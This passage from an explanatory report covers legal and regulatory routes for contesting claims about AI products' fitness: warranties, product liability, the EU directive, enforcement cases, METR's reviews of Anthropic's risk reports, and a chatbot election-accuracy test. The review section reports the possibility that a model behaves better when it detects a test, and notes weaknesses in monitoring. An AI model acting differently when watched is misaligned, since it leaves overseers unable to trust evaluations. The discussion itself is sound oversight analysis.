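- the program was unfit for that purpose and the hospital lost money as a result.

Reliance may be the hardest of these to prove. If the hospital had run its own trial of five programs and picked the best one, the vendor could argue that the hospital relied on its own judgment. Under Section 2-316, a buyer who examined the goods as fully as it wanted, or refused to examine them, also has no implied warranty against faults that an examination should have revealed. A hospital that sensibly tests a program before buying it may therefore weaken its legal claim, except for faults its test could not have found.

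The vendor can also exclude the warranty with a conspicuous written disclaimer, and words such as "as is" are normally enough. Free models nearly always carry such a disclaimer. Of the 500 open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined, 286 use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which disclaim fitness for a particular purpose.

An explicit promise is harder to disclaim. If the vendor wrote in an email that the program was accurate for children, this could be an *express warranty*, which a general disclaimer does not cancel. But if the signed contract has a clause replacing everything the parties said earlier, a court may disregard the email. A hospital that depends on such a promise should get it written into the contract.

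Even a hospital that wins may recover little. Suppose it spent $200,000 rechecking old cases and $2 million settling with one child's family. The code lets a buyer claim for such knock-on losses, but section 2-719 lets the contract exclude or limit them. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the hospital gets $80,000 towards its $2.2 million in losses. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable limit, but it rarely does so for a deal between two businesses.

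These rules also apply only to goods. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a model that a hospital uses over the internet may count as a service, in which case the implied warranty may not exist.

### What an injured patient can claim

The child's family never signed the contract, so its liability cap does not normally bind them. They can sue under product liability law, which in most US states makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective design or an inadequate warning. The manufacturer has to allow for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, and the jury that found Tesla one-third responsible for a distracted driver's crash evidently thought the company had not done enough. However, courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under these laws.

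A vendor may reply that it sold the program to experts. Under the *learned intermediary* rule, which most states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a maker that properly warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient. A related defence covers sales to professional buyers who already know of a danger. Relying on the buyer's expertise is fair when that expertise covers the fault in question. An emergency doctor knows that a drowsy child may be seriously ill, but cannot know that the program was trained on data from adults unless the vendor says so.

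The European Union has rewritten its rules with such cases in mind. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. An injured patient's case could go like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, though it must limit this to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
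3. If the maker does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.
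5. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This improves access to evidence and removes some of the maker's usual defences. A contract cannot exclude the maker's liability to the injured person. Nor can the maker reduce what it owes that person by showing that the hospital was also at fault, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital later.

But the directive lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Someone who lost a job or benefit because of a bad score cannot claim for that loss under it, and a hospital cannot claim for the money it spent on a useless program. The presumption about safety rules will also be less helpful at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties until December 2027 or later. Until then, claimants will have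 to rely on other safety laws, such as those for medical devices.

### When the state brings the case

A public authority can challenge a false claim before anyone is injured. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software and that the company said it had drafted more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate.

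A hospital cannot interpret this error rate without knowing what Pieces counted. If the rate were per summary, there would be fewer than 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If it were per sentence, and each summary had 20 sentences, there could be more than 1,000. The hospital would also need to know which errors count as severe, and who looked for them. By the rule of three, supporting a claim this strong would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, and someone who knows each patient's case would have to check them.

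After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General's office announced in 2024 that Pieces' figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces signed a settlement, and no court ruled on whether the figures were accurate. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately.

According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Either would make the company's claims easier to check, but the agreement expires after five years, and the state can end it after one if Pieces asks. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The settlement imposed none, so a company that exaggerates might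 expect that it would only have to rewrite its website.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, so the agency can ask for the evidence instead of running its own trial. In 2025 it challenged Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than a coin toss, and that the developer had trained the detector only on academic writing. The accuracy claim was therefore much too broad for the evidence. A claim about all emergency patients would have the same flaw if it rested on tests with only adults.

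In another case, brought in 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, of making false claims about how well they find weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement let certain schools cancel their scanner contracts. This is a better remedy than a corrected advertisement, because a school with an unsuitable scanner could stop paying for it.

Vaguer claims are harder to challenge. A state can check a claimed hallucination rate against a sample of summaries, but there is no agreed test for a claim that a chatbot is "safe". Companies may learn from the Pieces case to publish fewer numbers and rely more on vague assurances, which would leave customers with less to check.

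All these cases depend on an official choosing to bring them. A small hospital can complain to the attorney general, but it cannot make the office investigate.

### Reviews that a developer allows

An independent reviewer may find weaknesses that a customer would never discover. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October.

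Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case, with eight main claims and supporting claims for each. One main claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim. Anthropic says two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a weakness. For example, if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, this could undermine both Anthropic's tests of the current model and the company's beliefs about earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

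In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable.

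METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples left out of the public version led its reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer with only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and would have had no way to know this.

Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or stopped METR from publishing it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made small changes after its feedback but did not change any conclusions. They worked only from the internal report, so they could examine its reasoning but not collect their own evidence.

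METR got much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public saw less of the basis for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but have to trust METR about what it means. This requires considerable trust because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

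The reviews appear to be substantive. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

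Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's willingness to publish criticism partly answers the concern about closeness, but not the one about authority, because METR could only say so if Anthropic ignored a review.

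These reviews also concern catastrophic risk from the company's models in general, not their fitness for a particular job.

### A test under disputed conditions

Outsiders can test a public product without the developer's permission, but the developer can then object that they tested it wrongly. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions voters might ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the test had covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

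Of the answers to October's questions about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

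McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected that part of the test used the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web version.

The objection is fair for ordinary voters, who mostly use the app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations in the app were about elections or voting, and describes extra safeguards for them. But a company building a voter-information service on Claude would use the developer interface, so the disputed results may be the relevant ones for that customer. The testers' reply would be stronger if they published the two sets of results side by side.

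The two sides could settle this by putting the same 100 questions to both versions on the same day and having someone mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the safeguards cut the error rate from one in three to one in ten, the marker would find about 33 errors in one set and 10 in the other, a difference far too large to be chance. They would have to finish the test before the election on 3 November, though, and the testers published their report on 26 October and McQue's story appeared on 2 November.

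### How to contest a claim that a model is unfit

These routes mostly test claims that a product works, so they are of little use to a customer who thinks a developer has wrongly declared its model unfit. A developer that tells a hospital not to use its model on children has made no promise it could break. Consumer law punishes companies for overstating what a product can do, but hardly ever for understating it. A child who waited too long because the hospital had no program has no defective product to sue over, and the family will probably never learn that a program might have helped. The courts in the Anthropic cases did not decide whether Claude was fit for the disputed uses.

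The customer can buy from someone else or try to negotiate. If it has enough bargaining power, it can ask for a clause about future disputes before it signs. The clause should first require the developer to say whether a restriction is about reliability or principle, because a test can show that a model sorts children correctly but not that a company is wrong to refuse to help with mass surveillance.

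If a developer restricts a use because of reliability concerns, it should have to name the model version, the task and the kind of error that worries it. It should also have to hand over the results that led to the restriction and say what error rate would persuade it to lift the restriction. Without a stated rate, a developer can reject any result as not good enough. Anthropic gave no such rate in its public statement on autonomous weapons.

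The parties then need a way to find out who is right. Other industries already use versions of these three:

| Design | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptance test written into the contract | Whether the model reaches a pass mark that both sides chose | A weak customer may have to accept an impossible pass mark |
| A neutral tester | How often the model errs on cases that neither side controls | Someone still has to decide what follows from the result |
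| Expert determination | A technical disagreement, such as whether a test resembled real use | The losing side has little chance to appeal |

Buyers of custom software often use *acceptance tests* to decide whether a supplier has delivered what it promised and should get paid. A customer could use the same method to challenge a developer's claim that a model is unfit for some use. Suppose a developer restricts a hospital's use of its model for children because it says the model misses too many urgent cases. The hospital and the developer agree on 300 past cases of children who needed immediate care, on who will mark the answers, and on a maximum miss rate of 1 in 100. If the model meets this standard, the developer lifts the restriction for that version at that hospital.

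Now suppose the model misses two of the 300. The measured rate is below 1 in 100, which favors the hospital, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%. The test has therefore not shown whether the model is fit, and the contract has to say in advance who wins in this situation. When an error could kill a child, it makes sense to keep the restriction and test more cases. But the developer should share the cost of the extra tests. Otherwise, it could restrict any use it liked and leave customers to pay for proving it wrong.

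A *neutral tester* is most useful when the two sides do not trust each other with the evidence. The hospital may not want to hand over patients' records, and the developer could train its model on the test cases if it saw them. A laboratory that both sides accept could hold the cases and run the model on them. It could also serve many small hospitals that each see too few seriously ill children to run a test alone. For military uses, the testers would need security clearance, and the public might learn only whether the model passed. If the developer alone pays the laboratory and can end the arrangement, the laboratory has the same problem that Gyges sees in METR.

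In *expert determination*, the parties' contract appoints an independent specialist to decide a technical question and makes the decision binding, usually with exceptions for fraud and obvious mistakes. The specialist can investigate as well as listen to lawyers, and is normally quicker and cheaper than a court. This suits narrow questions that an expert in emergency medicine could decide, such as whether the 300 children resembled the hospital's usual patients, or whether sending a child with a mild concussion to the waiting room counts as a miss. The expert should not decide whether 1 in 100 is an acceptable rate, because medical knowledge is not enough to answer that.

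Speed is important because a model may be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ends. British construction law has a useful precedent. Since the 1990s, either party to most building contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must comply with the decision for the time being, even if one later goes to court. Builders need a quick decision because work cannot stop for two years during a lawsuit. But for AI, a provisional decision to lift a restriction could do harm that no later judgment would undo. A safer rule would let the hospital run a silent trial during the dispute to collect more evidence.

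The three designs work better together. The contract could set the pass mark, a laboratory could run the test, and an expert could settle disputes about the marking. This might cost more than the program itself for one hospital and one use, but the cost per hospital would be small if hundreds of hospitals wanted the same use. A developer may well prefer one thorough test to hundreds of separate disputes.

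A developer that loses the dispute will worry about liability if a child is then harmed. The hospital could agree to reimburse the developer for claims from the disputed use, as long as the developer disclosed everything it knew. The family should keep its right to sue both the developer and the hospital, as the new EU directive requires. A small hospital may be unable to afford to reimburse the developer without insurance, and an insurer would probably want to see the test results before selling it a policy.
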